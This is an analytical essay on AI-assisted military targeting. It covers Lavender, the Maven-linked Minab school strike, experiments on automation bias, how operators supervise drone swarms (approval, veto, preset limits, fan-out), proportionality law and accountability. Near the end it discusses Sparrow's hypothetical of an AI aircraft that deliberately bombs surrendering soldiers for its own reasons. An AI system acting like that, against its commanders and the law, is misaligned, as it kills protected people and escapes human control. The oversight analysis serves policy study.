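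The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described the program in *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine in April 2024. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 of them. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the program right about 90 percent of the time, and approved its use. After that, the officers said, nobody had to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

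At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five weeks of full-time work. If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly included. Checking that a target is male would catch very few of these mistakes. It would miss a man who was listed because he shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

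The Israeli army denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal and military criteria, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for each strike individually.

Some of this dispute is about wording. A database that cross-references sources could also produce a ranked list of suspects, and an analyst would probably see that list as a recommendation whatever the system was called. But there is also a factual disagreement about what the analysts did, which only records of individual approvals could settle. The press account's sources are anonymous, but there are six of them and their descriptions are specific. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, is rightly cautious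 and says only that Israel has "reportedly" used AI-enabled software to inform its targeting in Gaza.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The best account of how this happened is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times. It relies on officials who worked on a Pentagon inquiry, and the Pentagon has not released the inquiry's report.

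The mistake began long before any software recommended the target. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility.

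Planners loaded the site into the Maven Smart System, along with other potential targets. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and run operations. The site ended up on the list of recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare such lists, but with Maven much of the work took minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

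Some people at Central Command, which ran the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not say why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. If both accounts are right, each side assumed the other was checking the data.

Central Command's team of specialists in preventing civilian harm might have reviewed the site, but the team had shrunk from ten people to one, and commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such a review was customary but not required. Bloomberg's sources were not sure that a review would have caught the error, although the team's job included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target.

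It is also unclear what images the planners used. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that the images were seven years old and did not show the school, but the painted walls were already there seven years before the strike. The images may have been older than reported, or they may have shown the building without anyone recognising it as a school.

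In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The mission said the US failure to update its databases and to confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence" (The Times of Israel's *UN mission*). It also found that the school building was the intended point of impact, so the strike was not a missed shot at the base next door (Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

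It seems fairly well established that Maven put a wrongly labelled site on a list of recommendations, that it greatly shortened the work of compiling the list, and that some staff trusted it to do a check it did not do. People had mislabelled the site years earlier, and nobody has shown that AI mistook the school for a barracks. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* rightly stresses that the published reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, has said that people kept final authority over what to strike and when.

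That leaves open what the person who gave the approval looked at and for how long, which is the most important fact about it. The inquiry may have established this, but Bloomberg reported in October that senior officials planned to hold back the report until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and the Pentagon had announced no release date.

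The strike might well have happened without Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Planners had put a Yugoslav military agency at the wrong address, and the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. Staff in 2026 working from the same outdated entry for the school could have put it on a target list by hand. But they would have taken longer, and someone might have looked at a recent picture.

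### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Computer Weekly's *Will autonomous weapons make humans passive participants in war?* defines it more strictly as following the computer even against contradictory evidence or one's own perceptions. The Patriot crews fit the first definition better than the second, because they had little contradictory evidence.

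Accidents are a poor measure of the tendency because nobody investigates the cases where trusting the machine worked. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured it in an experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After their first answer, most received a suggestion from either an AI system or a human analyst, with varying claims about how reliable it was. Participants could then change their answer.

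The main result was that people's response to AI advice varied with how much they already knew about AI. Those with the least knowledge and experience were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited skill overrate their own ability. Responses also varied with the difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and the confidence attributed to the adviser.

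Perhaps armies should train their officers past the dangerous middle of the curve, but Horowitz and Kahn did not test the effect of teaching people about AI. They compared people whose knowledge of it already differed, and who may have differed in many other ways. The participants were also members of the public, who had no experience of identifying aircraft and nothing to lose by being wrong.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to an attack decision in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In a simulated drone mission, participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one image again without its mark and had to identify it as enemy or civilian and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed themselves, and their accuracy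 fell substantially.

Suppose a person is right 70 percent of the time, an adviser disagrees at random half the time, and the person accepts the adviser's answer in two of every three disagreements. The person's accuracy would fall to about 57 percent. If the first answer was good, a review by such a person would be worse than no review.

But giving way is sometimes right. If the adviser were right 90 percent of the time and its errors were independent of the person's, it would be right in about 79 percent of its disagreements with that same person, who should usually defer to it. The participants' problem was that they couldn't tell a good adviser from a useless one. A commander who has never seen a targeting system's error rate on similar targets is in much the same position.

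### When software can catch mistakes

Supporters of targeting software can point out that people make terrible mistakes without it. In August 2021, the American military misidentified a target in Kabul and killed ten civilians in a drone strike. On the Vincennes, a simple alert that the aircraft was climbing might have saved 290 lives. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more AI could help, for example by comparing a proposed target with public sources such as Google Maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review (NDTV).

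Such a check would have had a good chance of catching the error at Minab. Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but thin evidence, because it doesn't include how many errors the software missed or how many correct entries it wrongly flagged.

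An example shows why those counts matter. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, ten of them wrong, and a careful human review takes half an hour per target. Reviewing everything would take 500 hours. If software flags nine of the ten wrong targets and about 20 of the 990 correct ones (2 percent), reviewing only the 29 flagged targets would take less than 15 hours. If the reviewers recognised every flagged error, only one wrong target would remain.

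That is much better than no review at all. It takes 97 percent less work than the full review, but it leaves one error that nobody will look at, and people may trust that entry more because it wasn't flagged. If the software flagged 30 percent of the good entries instead, reviewers would face about 300 false alarms and might start dismissing flags without reading them.

The benefit also depends on where the software gets its facts. A program that checks the targeting database against another copy of the same database would not have flagged the school in Minab, just as the databases in 1999 did not show the embassy. A recent photograph or a public map could have contradicted the record. The checks have to come early enough for someone to cancel the strike, and the flag has to show the reviewer what is wrong.

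When software lets staff finish a target list in minutes, they could spend the hours saved examining the doubtful entries. In the Iran war, commanders seem to have used much of the speed to prepare a very large attack quickly, which the software made possible but did not force them to do.

An army could test fairly easily whether its reviewers are really making decisions when they approve targets. In exercises, it could add known errors, such as schools, to the target list and count how many the reviewers reject. A reviewer who approved nine of ten planted schools would clearly not be deciding anything. The approval rate alone is not enough to judge by, since a reviewer who approves 98 percent of targets might be careless or might have a very good list.

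### A network of AI agents

In June 2026, less than four months after Minab, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, described "an interoperable network of AI agents" that would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

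The agents could improve checking. One might look for recent construction at a site while another searches public records for a school or clinic, work that overstretched staff tend to skip. Under the revised US targeting doctrine, AI would compare data from several platforms in this way, but the doctrine also warns against relying too much on the output without human oversight.

But agents can also agree only because they rely on the same source. If one proposes a site from the database, a second summarises the entry and a third checks the summary against the rules of engagement, a commander may see three approvals that all rest on one outdated entry. The commander would need to know which agents had looked at fresh evidence and which had only read another agent's report.

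In the statement, Stanley promises human judgment but doesn't specify how much evidence a commander must see or how much time the commander must get to examine it. Central Command could have made the same promise about Minab, where, according to its commander, people had the final say.

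## Approval, veto and limits set in advance: three ways to supervise a swarm

A promise to keep human judgment in every attack by a swarm could mean three different things. A person might approve each attack before it happens. A person might watch the swarm and stop any attack that looks wrong. Or a commander might decide before launch what kind of target the swarm may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and then leave it alone. Armed forces can combine these, but each places different demands on the person, the radio link and the machine.

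| | Approval | Veto | Limits set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person must | Examine each target and refuse the bad ones | Watch throughout and notice a mistake in time | Foresee what the swarm could meet in the whole area, for the whole period |
| The link must | Carry the evidence out and the answer back before each attack | Work until it is too late to stop the attack | Do nothing after launch |
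| The machine must | Wait for an answer | Announce each attack early enough, and stop on command | Keep track of its position, the time, the type of target and the number of strikes |
| If the person does nothing | No attack happens | The attack goes ahead | Any attack within the limits goes ahead |

The last row matters most when something goes wrong. If the operator is distracted or an enemy jams the link, a swarm that needs approval holds back, while a swarm under a veto attacks anyway. A veto therefore protects people only while the operator is alert and connected.

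Limits still apply when the radio fails, but some are much easier to enforce than others. Each robot needs only a clock to follow a time limit. To stay within an area limit, it has to know its position, which is harder when an enemy jams satellite navigation. The reliability of a limit on the type of target depends on how well the software recognizes targets.

A limit on the number of strikes is hard to apply to a swarm. If a commander allows three strikes and the swarm splits into two groups that can't communicate, each group could make three, for a total of six. The commander could prevent this by choosing three drones before launch and allowing each of them one strike. But if two of those drones crash before striking, the swarm can make only one strike, however many other drones are still flying.

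UNIDIR treats limits on space and time as part of commanding a swarm, because they restrict what the swarm can encounter even if they don't directly change how it behaves. For example, if civilian cars cross an area at random, one every 20 minutes on average, the chance that none crosses while the swarm is active is about 90 percent over two minutes but only 22 percent over half an hour. A commander who has seen that the area is empty can reasonably rely on that for a couple of minutes, but not much longer.

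### How many robots one person can serve

Approval and veto both depend on how many robots a person can attend to. Roboticists estimate this with a measure called fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used to describe how much of a person's attention a robot takes up. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave an early equation for it. The usual version is

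FO = NT/IT + 1

NT, the neglect time, is how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. IT, the interaction time, is how long a person needs to restore it. If a robot can work alone for 55 seconds and then needs five seconds of attention, the fan-out is 55/5 + 1 = 12. The operator spends five seconds on each of 12 robots and returns to the first one after a minute, just as it needs attention again.

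This schedule leaves the operator no time to rest, think or deal with anything unexpected. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. At 70 percent, the operator in the example could serve eight robots.

A robot also has to wait when the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the waiting time, WT, to the equation, which becomes FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1. An average wait of five seconds would cut the fan-out in the example from 12 to 6.5.

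An experiment tested the effect of waiting on 12 people, mostly officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft on a strike mission. The most automated version of the software armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Across all versions, aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, and 35 seconds when they were queuing for the operator's attention. Under a high workload, counting this waiting time reduced the estimated number of aircraft a person could handle by up to 67 percent. The reduction was 36 percent even with the veto version, which was supposed to relieve the operator of most of the work.

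Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the reason for the delays is more informative. Operators struggled most with the version that recommended ways to smooth out their schedule, because they became absorbed in rearranging it and overlooked other problems. Software that helps supervisors with one part of their job can evidently make them worse at the rest.

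More recent work also suggests that the older estimates are too high. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates how long a robot can manage alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could handle. The new model predicts a larger shortfall when the operator's estimate is less accurate.

### Four seconds per target

A more basic problem with using fan-out to measure oversight is that it counts how many robots a person can keep working, even if those robots are attacking the wrong targets. If better software raised the neglect time to an hour, with the same five seconds of attention, the formula would give a fan-out of 721 for a swarm that was very productive but had almost no supervision.

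The formula also assumes that robots need attention one after another. A swarm that finds a column of vehicles may propose all of them almost at once. If 30 proposals arrive in two minutes, the operator has four seconds for each, about long enough to read a label and a score.

Suppose a swarm proposes 30 attacks at once and a proper check of each takes 20 seconds. In two minutes, the operator can check six. If every attack needs approval, the other 24 wait, but under a veto with a two-minute deadline they go ahead unchecked. A force that switches from approval to veto to save time may therefore let most attacks go ahead unchecked, even if the operator works just as carefully and quickly as before.

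Checking all 30 properly would take ten minutes. The swarm could be limited to proposing three targets a minute, but some of the vehicles might escape in the meantime. The operator could instead approve the column as a whole. *Two Invariants of Human-Swarm Interaction* (Brown, Goodrich and colleagues) might seem to support this, since it argues that people should perceive and manage a swarm as a single unit.

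Their argument, however, concerns how a swarm moves. A person can see a flock's shape and direction at a glance. The lawfulness of 30 targets can't be judged from the group as a whole in the same way, because one of the vehicles in the column may be an ambulance. Approving the targets together is reasonable only if someone has established that they are alike in the respects that matter.

### One commander and a hundred robots

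OFFSET, the DARPA programme that tested large swarms in mock towns, produced the best-known evidence that one person can direct many robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied two commanders from one OFFSET team at the programme's final exercise in November 2021. The two took turns directing the swarm through a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. The commander could choose a task, such as surveying the outside of a building, and let software pick suitable robots nearby. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* (2024) compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

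An algorithm estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, using measurements such as heart-rate variability, posture and noise. It classified 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17. The commanders crossed the overload threshold often, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed their missions. Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with an emphatic yes.

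That is good evidence that one trained person can direct such a swarm, but weaker evidence that an ordinary soldier could. Both commanders had helped to develop the system and used it for several hours a week, and other people changed the drones' batteries. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team that divided the human work into five roles, with one person planning the mission and another operating the swarm. The programme's stated aim also involved two people, "a single operator working alongside a swarm commander", according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*.

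The study offers hardly any evidence about judging targets. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and other objects, and the robots looked up each tag's number to find out what it represented, so nobody had to decide whether a person was a fighter. Half an hour of overload is also hard to interpret without knowing what the commander was deciding at the time, because a few overloaded minutes would matter much more during an attack than during a survey.

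### Sharing a choice with the swarm

*Human-Collective Collaborative Site Selection* (Cody, Roundtree and Adams, 2020) tested more directly how well people can correct a swarm's decisions. Each of the 28 operators supervised four groups of 200 simulated drones. Each group had to find the best nearby site and move there (a best-of-*n* problem). The study used two versions of a decision rule inspired by honeybees. The original version favoured sites close to the group's base because the drones could visit them more quickly, while the corrected version compensated for distance.

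The operators could add support for a site, tell a group to abandon one, or order it to settle on one. In another condition, the drones only explored and the operator made every choice. The table shows the results for the difficult decisions, where the best site was far away.

| Who decided | Correct choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Drones with the original rule | 7% | 3.2 minutes |
| The same drones with an operator | 56% | 4.2 minutes |
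| Drones with the corrected rule | 64% | 5.8 minutes |
| The same drones with an operator | 81% | 4.7 minutes |
| The operator alone | 88% | 6.2 minutes |

Operators improved both versions and also made the corrected one faster, but supervision did not fully make up for a bad rule. With the original rule, operators who could intervene still let the drones choose the wrong site 44 percent of the time. The same operators were wrong only 12 percent of the time when nothing happened without their decision. With the corrected rule, the remaining gap was not statistically significant.

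Making every decision themselves took operators longer, but they found it less demanding. They reported about 50 percent more time pressure when the drones could decide by themselves, probably because they had to act before the drones did. A supervisor with a veto must also act before the drones do. Practice may explain part of the difference, though, since every operator did the operator-only version last.

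The operators' screen showed the estimated quality of each site as a shade of green, so they could usually see which site was best and only had to get the drones to choose it. People supervising an attack would not have this advantage, because no sensor can measure whether attacking a target would be lawful.

The experiment also shows why a veto needs a fast way to reach the robots. An order to settle on a site went to only two drones at the base, which passed it on to the others. Brown and colleagues explain that an operator who can influence all the robots at once can change the group quickly, but one who can reach only a few may need to persist for a long time and may still fail. Spreading an order from robot to robot is fine when the group is choosing a site, but it could easily be too slow for calling off an attack.

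### When it is better to leave a swarm alone

Commands can also do harm if they come too soon. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence". In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people steered 40 simulated robots around an open space to find hidden targets. After each command, every robot misjudged the new direction slightly, then corrected itself by averaging its direction with its neighbours'. If another command came before the robots had finished correcting, it introduced new errors, so frequent commands tended to scatter the swarm.

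In some trials, messages took ten seconds to travel each way. Operators had to wait to see what their commands did, so they gave 18 per trial instead of 28, and the swarm held together better as a result. But they found an average of only 16.7 targets, compared with 19.9 without the delay, so the benefit of giving fewer commands did not make up for working with old information. When the screen predicted where each robot was going, operators working with the delay found 18.9 targets, which was not significantly different from the average without it.

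In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) later proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of mathematical models of swarms, and noted that people are limited in judging the best moment to step in. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that people can learn to get close to the best timing, especially with a display that shows how close the robots are to agreement.

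This makes it hard to know when to use a veto, because a swarm that is still settling can look much like one that is going wrong. Waiting is sensible when the worst outcome is a slow search, but in an attack the operator may not get another chance to intervene. The command to stop should therefore work whatever state the swarm is in, even if commands to steer it are better delayed. Walker and colleagues' robots could stop by switching off their motors, but aircraft can't, so their designers have to decide in advance what "stop" means, such as circling or flying home.

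### When the situation changes after approval

An approval applies to the situation the person saw, and four changes are especially likely to make it outdated. In each case the swarm could stop, carry on or request approval again, and every option has a military disadvantage.

| Change | Stop | Carry on | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The link fails | An enemy can defeat any attack by jamming | Nobody can call off a mistaken attack, which might hit friendly troops | The swarm must wait for the link, and the target may leave |
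| Another robot takes over a lost robot's task | One target survives | The swarm may waste a drone on something already destroyed | The operator loses a few seconds |
| Civilians enter the area | The target may escape, and the enemy may learn to stay near civilians | Civilian deaths may cost the attacker support and turn people against it | The swarm uses up battery power while it waits |
| The swarm regroups | The force loses the benefit of an adaptable swarm | The swarm may spend its drones on targets nobody wanted | The operator gets a new plan at a busy moment |

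A remotely supervised swarm that stopped every time it lost contact with its supervisor would be useless against an enemy with jammers. The stops would be disruptive even without jamming. The robots in Adams and colleagues' study periodically lost contact because their network needed a clear line of sight to a base station.

Whether a drone should continue an attack after losing contact depends mostly on how old and how specific the approval is. In the Maryland demonstration, the drones flew the last 200 metres by themselves, which would take ten seconds at 20 metres per second. A decision made ten seconds ago about one tank is probably still sound, but one made 20 minutes ago about "vehicles near the bridge" may not be. Approvals could therefore expire. For example, a drone might be allowed to finish an attack within 30 seconds of its last contact, but have to break off after that.

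Losing the radio link should never give the swarm more freedom. If a swarm that needed approval could choose its own targets once the link failed, an enemy with a jammer, or even a thunderstorm, could remove human supervision.

The ability to replace lost robots is one of the main reasons for using a swarm. In OFFSET, a robot could automatically hand its task to another when its battery ran low, which makes sense for surveying a building. In an attack, the replacement has to find the approved target again, from a different angle and perhaps minutes later. It may also be unclear whether the missing drone crashed on the way or reached the target. If it reached the target, a second strike could kill people who have come to help the wounded. Carrying on is reasonable if the replacement can confirm that it has the same target and that the situation hasn't changed. Otherwise, the operator should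 decide again, which takes only a few seconds.

**Civilians in the area.** Additional Protocol I requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive, not whenever a civilian appears. But a machine that can't judge proportionality can't reliably tell when it may continue, so the best default is to pause, ask a person, and break off if no answer comes. An enemy could exploit this by keeping civilians close, and software that mistakes soldiers for civilians would abandon some lawful attacks. In either case, the attacker can often try again later.

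A swarm has an advantage here, because any of its cameras may see people that the others miss. The swarm should not put such a sighting to a vote, because nine drones may see an empty courtyard while the tenth sees a family through a gap in the wall.

Suppose an operator approves an attack by six drones on three trucks. Two drones fail, the trucks separate, and the swarm reassigns the remaining drones. If the approval was for those three trucks, it hardly matters which drone attacks which truck. But if the swarm loses track of one truck and substitutes another, it has chosen a new target, even though the plan still includes three trucks.

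Requesting approval for every rearrangement would swamp the operator with mostly trivial questions. A better approval would specify what the operator judged: the vehicles, the area, the time limit and the maximum expected harm to civilians. The swarm could then rearrange itself freely and request approval again only if one of those things changed.

### What asking again demands of the operator

Whether asking again makes a decision safer depends on the state of the person who has to answer. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, warns that supervising machines is less tiring than steering them but more boring, so attention drifts. An operator who suddenly has to take over needs time to work out what has happened, and may make a rushed decision without that time.

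Two small studies from 2026 fit this concern. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, 18 volunteers directed robots with the help of a language model while instruments recorded their heart rate and sweat response. The readings stayed fairly steady while the robots completed tasks by themselves, but indicated more pressure when a task failed and the volunteer had to step in.

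Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, studied how people are affected when robots join or leave a swarm. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people were asked what colour it had been. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next hardly affected accuracy, but people did worse after the number rose by eight than when it stayed the same. After a small drop, they generally found a clip at least as demanding as one with the same number of drones that didn't follow a drop, as if they had not yet recovered from the larger group.

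Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that spotting a missing drone is an artificial task, because software could do it. Still, the result suggests that operators perform worst just after two groups merge, which is also when the swarm is most likely to have a new plan for them to approve. The researchers suggest adding drones gradually where possible.

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which discusses swarms in disaster response, argues that the main ethical question is whether people can understand what is happening and respond to it, rather than whether they "stay in control". The same standard seems right when a swarm asks for approval again. People will mostly approve a message that says only "plan updated, continue?", so the request should show what has changed since the earlier approval, with the evidence for it. The swarm should treat silence as a refusal.

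### Missiles that leave no time to ask

When silence counts as refusal, an operator may not have time to approve every shot against incoming missiles. A missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears on radar 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If the defenders need 20 seconds to intercept it, the operator has 30 seconds to decide. If each check takes 20 seconds, the operator can check one missile but not two that arrive together.

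Delay is also more dangerous in defence than in attack, because a ship's crew may die if its defences respond too late, while an attacker who waits usually just loses an opportunity. A ship's defences also cover a limited area, and incoming missiles are unusually easy to identify by fixed rules. For these reasons, limits set in advance are a reasonable way to supervise missile defence, provided a person can stop the system.

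How people set the limits still matters. Verbruggen contrasts two American air defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Commanders of Aegis ships write specific rules for each mission, and someone has to insert a physical key before the system can fire. Patriot operators choose from several ready-made modes. Some analysts argue that Aegis therefore carries out the intentions of the commander, and Patriot those of its designers and testers. The overly broad Patriot rules that contributed to the Tornado's loss support that argument.

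The exception should depend on how little time there is and how narrow the type of target is, rather than on whether someone calls the mission defensive. A swarm that searches the countryside for missile launchers may have a defensive purpose, but it covers a large area full of other vehicles, and its commander usually has time to look at what it finds. Some defensive missions leave more time than missile defence does. Drones that appear three kilometres away and approach at 30 metres per second take 100 seconds to arrive. An operator can't check 30 of them individually in that time, but may well be able to confirm that the group is hostile.

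Lockheed Martin's defensive swarm forms its barrier automatically but leaves interception to an operator, which seems a sensible way to use those seconds. An attacking swarm could likewise move into position by itself and then wait for approval.

Attackers usually choose when to launch, how many drones to send and how quickly those drones may propose targets. A force that sends 30 drones at once and then has no time to check their targets has caused its own shortage of time. Attackers sometimes face real deadlines, however, such as when enemy artillery is about to fire on their troops.

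## Why some decisions are said to belong to people

Some people think that a person should make certain decisions in an attack however good the equipment becomes, even if better radios keep supervisors in touch with a swarm for longer and better recognition software sends them fewer bad proposals. Their reasons are the law, the need for someone to answer for deaths, and the dignity of the people under attack. Their opponents reply that the number of wrongful deaths matters more than who made the decision, and that machines might reduce that number.

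### Judging whether harm is excessive

The legal argument concerns proportionality and has three steps:

1. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, and both depend on the circumstances. Destroying a bridge may be very useful an hour before enemy troops reach it and pointless an hour after they have crossed.
2. Comparing the two therefore takes judgement, and the law assigns that judgement to people. Additional Protocol I addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
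3. A person who leaves the judgement to a machine has not carried out the duty.

The first step seems right, since even the ethical governor's table of permitted harm worked only because people had supplied the numbers. The second step is easier to dispute, because the treaty dates from 1977, when only people could have planned an attack. A post on the ICRC's law blog argues that if human decision-making is not an essential part of the law, a machine that distinguished civilians from fighters more accurately would serve the law's purpose better. The ICRC itself rejects that reading.

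The third step is too strong. According to SIPRI (2023), states seem to agree that people may, within limits, use autonomous functions to support, inform and carry out parts of these judgements. So the dispute is mostly about how much of the judging a person can do before launch.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that a person can do all of it by choosing when, where and how to use the weapon. In its main example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilian staff and is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small autonomous drone would kill all the soldiers but only three to five of the civilians, mistaking them for fighters because, for example, it can confuse a mop with a rifle. The paper concludes that an attacker who knows all this may use the drone, and must prefer it to the bomb. On this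 view, the law regulates attacks rather than weapons, and the attack is the act of the person who launches the drone.

The example is persuasive if those are the only two choices, but it assumes that the attacker can reliably predict the drone's mistakes, and critics doubt that commanders will be able to. It also leaves out a drone with a pilot, who could probably tell a mop from a rifle. In the ICRC's view, the law may require the attacker to use a weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike instead, if using it is feasible and the chance to intervene would reduce civilian harm.

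A forecast that was right at launch can also be wrong by the time of the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army has temporarily taken over to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. Attackers must do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so the ICRC holds that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution.

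However, a judgement can become outdated while any weapon is on its way to the target. A cruise missile can fly for an hour or more, so commanders aim it at things that are unlikely to change, such as a headquarters. The reply therefore supports limiting autonomous weapons to targets of this kind, and to small areas and short periods, but it doesn't show that a person must approve every shot.

People can stop being lawful targets faster than any other target, since a soldier can gain legal protection within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that the law protects soldiers who *clearly* express an intention to surrender, and that machines can recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. It adds that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them, so it requires less of a pilot attacking a trench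 from the air than of a soldier standing in it.

The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. If an army is judged by the information available to its weapons, it could lower the standard it has to meet by sending weapons with poor sensors. The ICRC warns that swarms are a particular danger. If an army used many weapons that attack people but can't recognise surrender, they could keep striking soldiers who had given up until none were left alive, which may violate the ban on fighting without taking prisoners.

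The ICRC also doubts that a commander can judge a complex swarm in advance. If its behaviour emerges from interactions among the robots, the commander can know at best how probable each outcome is. The ICRC thinks this could make some swarms that rely on machine learning indiscriminate by nature, and so unlawful everywhere. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* answers that a weapon only has to be predictable enough for a particular mission. That is the better test, since gunners also work with probabilities. But they know from long experience how widely their shells scatter, and nobody has comparable records for a large swarm in a town.

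### Who answers for a death

In the paper *Killer Robots*, which shares its title with Krishnan's later book, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) asked who would deserve the blame if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. Sparrow imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI has not malfunctioned but acts for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources.

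Sparrow's main premise is that nobody can fight a war justly unless someone can answer for the deaths in it. An army that kills people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin and leaves their families with no one to explain why they died. Sparrow then considers who might answer for the bombing.

The programmers may not be to blame if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, it may do things they could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander is a better candidate for blame, because an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to blame the commander, who did not control the choice.

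The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that we could hold it responsible only if we could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war instead of a soldier would not spare anyone. Sparrow expects military robots to remain like child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but not mature enough to bear the blame. Sparrow concludes that using such robots would be wrong.

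The argument depends on a kind of autonomy that no known weapon has. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of the time were like other long-range weapons that may go astray. The same is true of today's weakly autonomous weapons. For example, whoever launches a V2U into a town can foresee that it may attack civilians. For such weapons, the person who decided to launch is usually the right person to blame.

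Horowitz describes a proposal that would go further and extend command responsibility to war crimes by robots. Under this legal doctrine, commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and did not act. The analogy is loose, because a robot can't commit a crime or fear a court martial, but the rule would give commanders a strong incentive to use robots only when they were confident of the result. Like Sparrow, Horowitz sees that this could be unfair, because a robot might malfunction through no fault of the commander.

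Criminal guilt usually requires knowledge or intention, so a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon may not be guilty of any crime. This already happens with other weapons, as it did with the Patriot in 2003. Sparrow allows for such accidents and objects only to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to find someone responsible. How often this is impossible will depend partly on how well armies train commanders and keep records.

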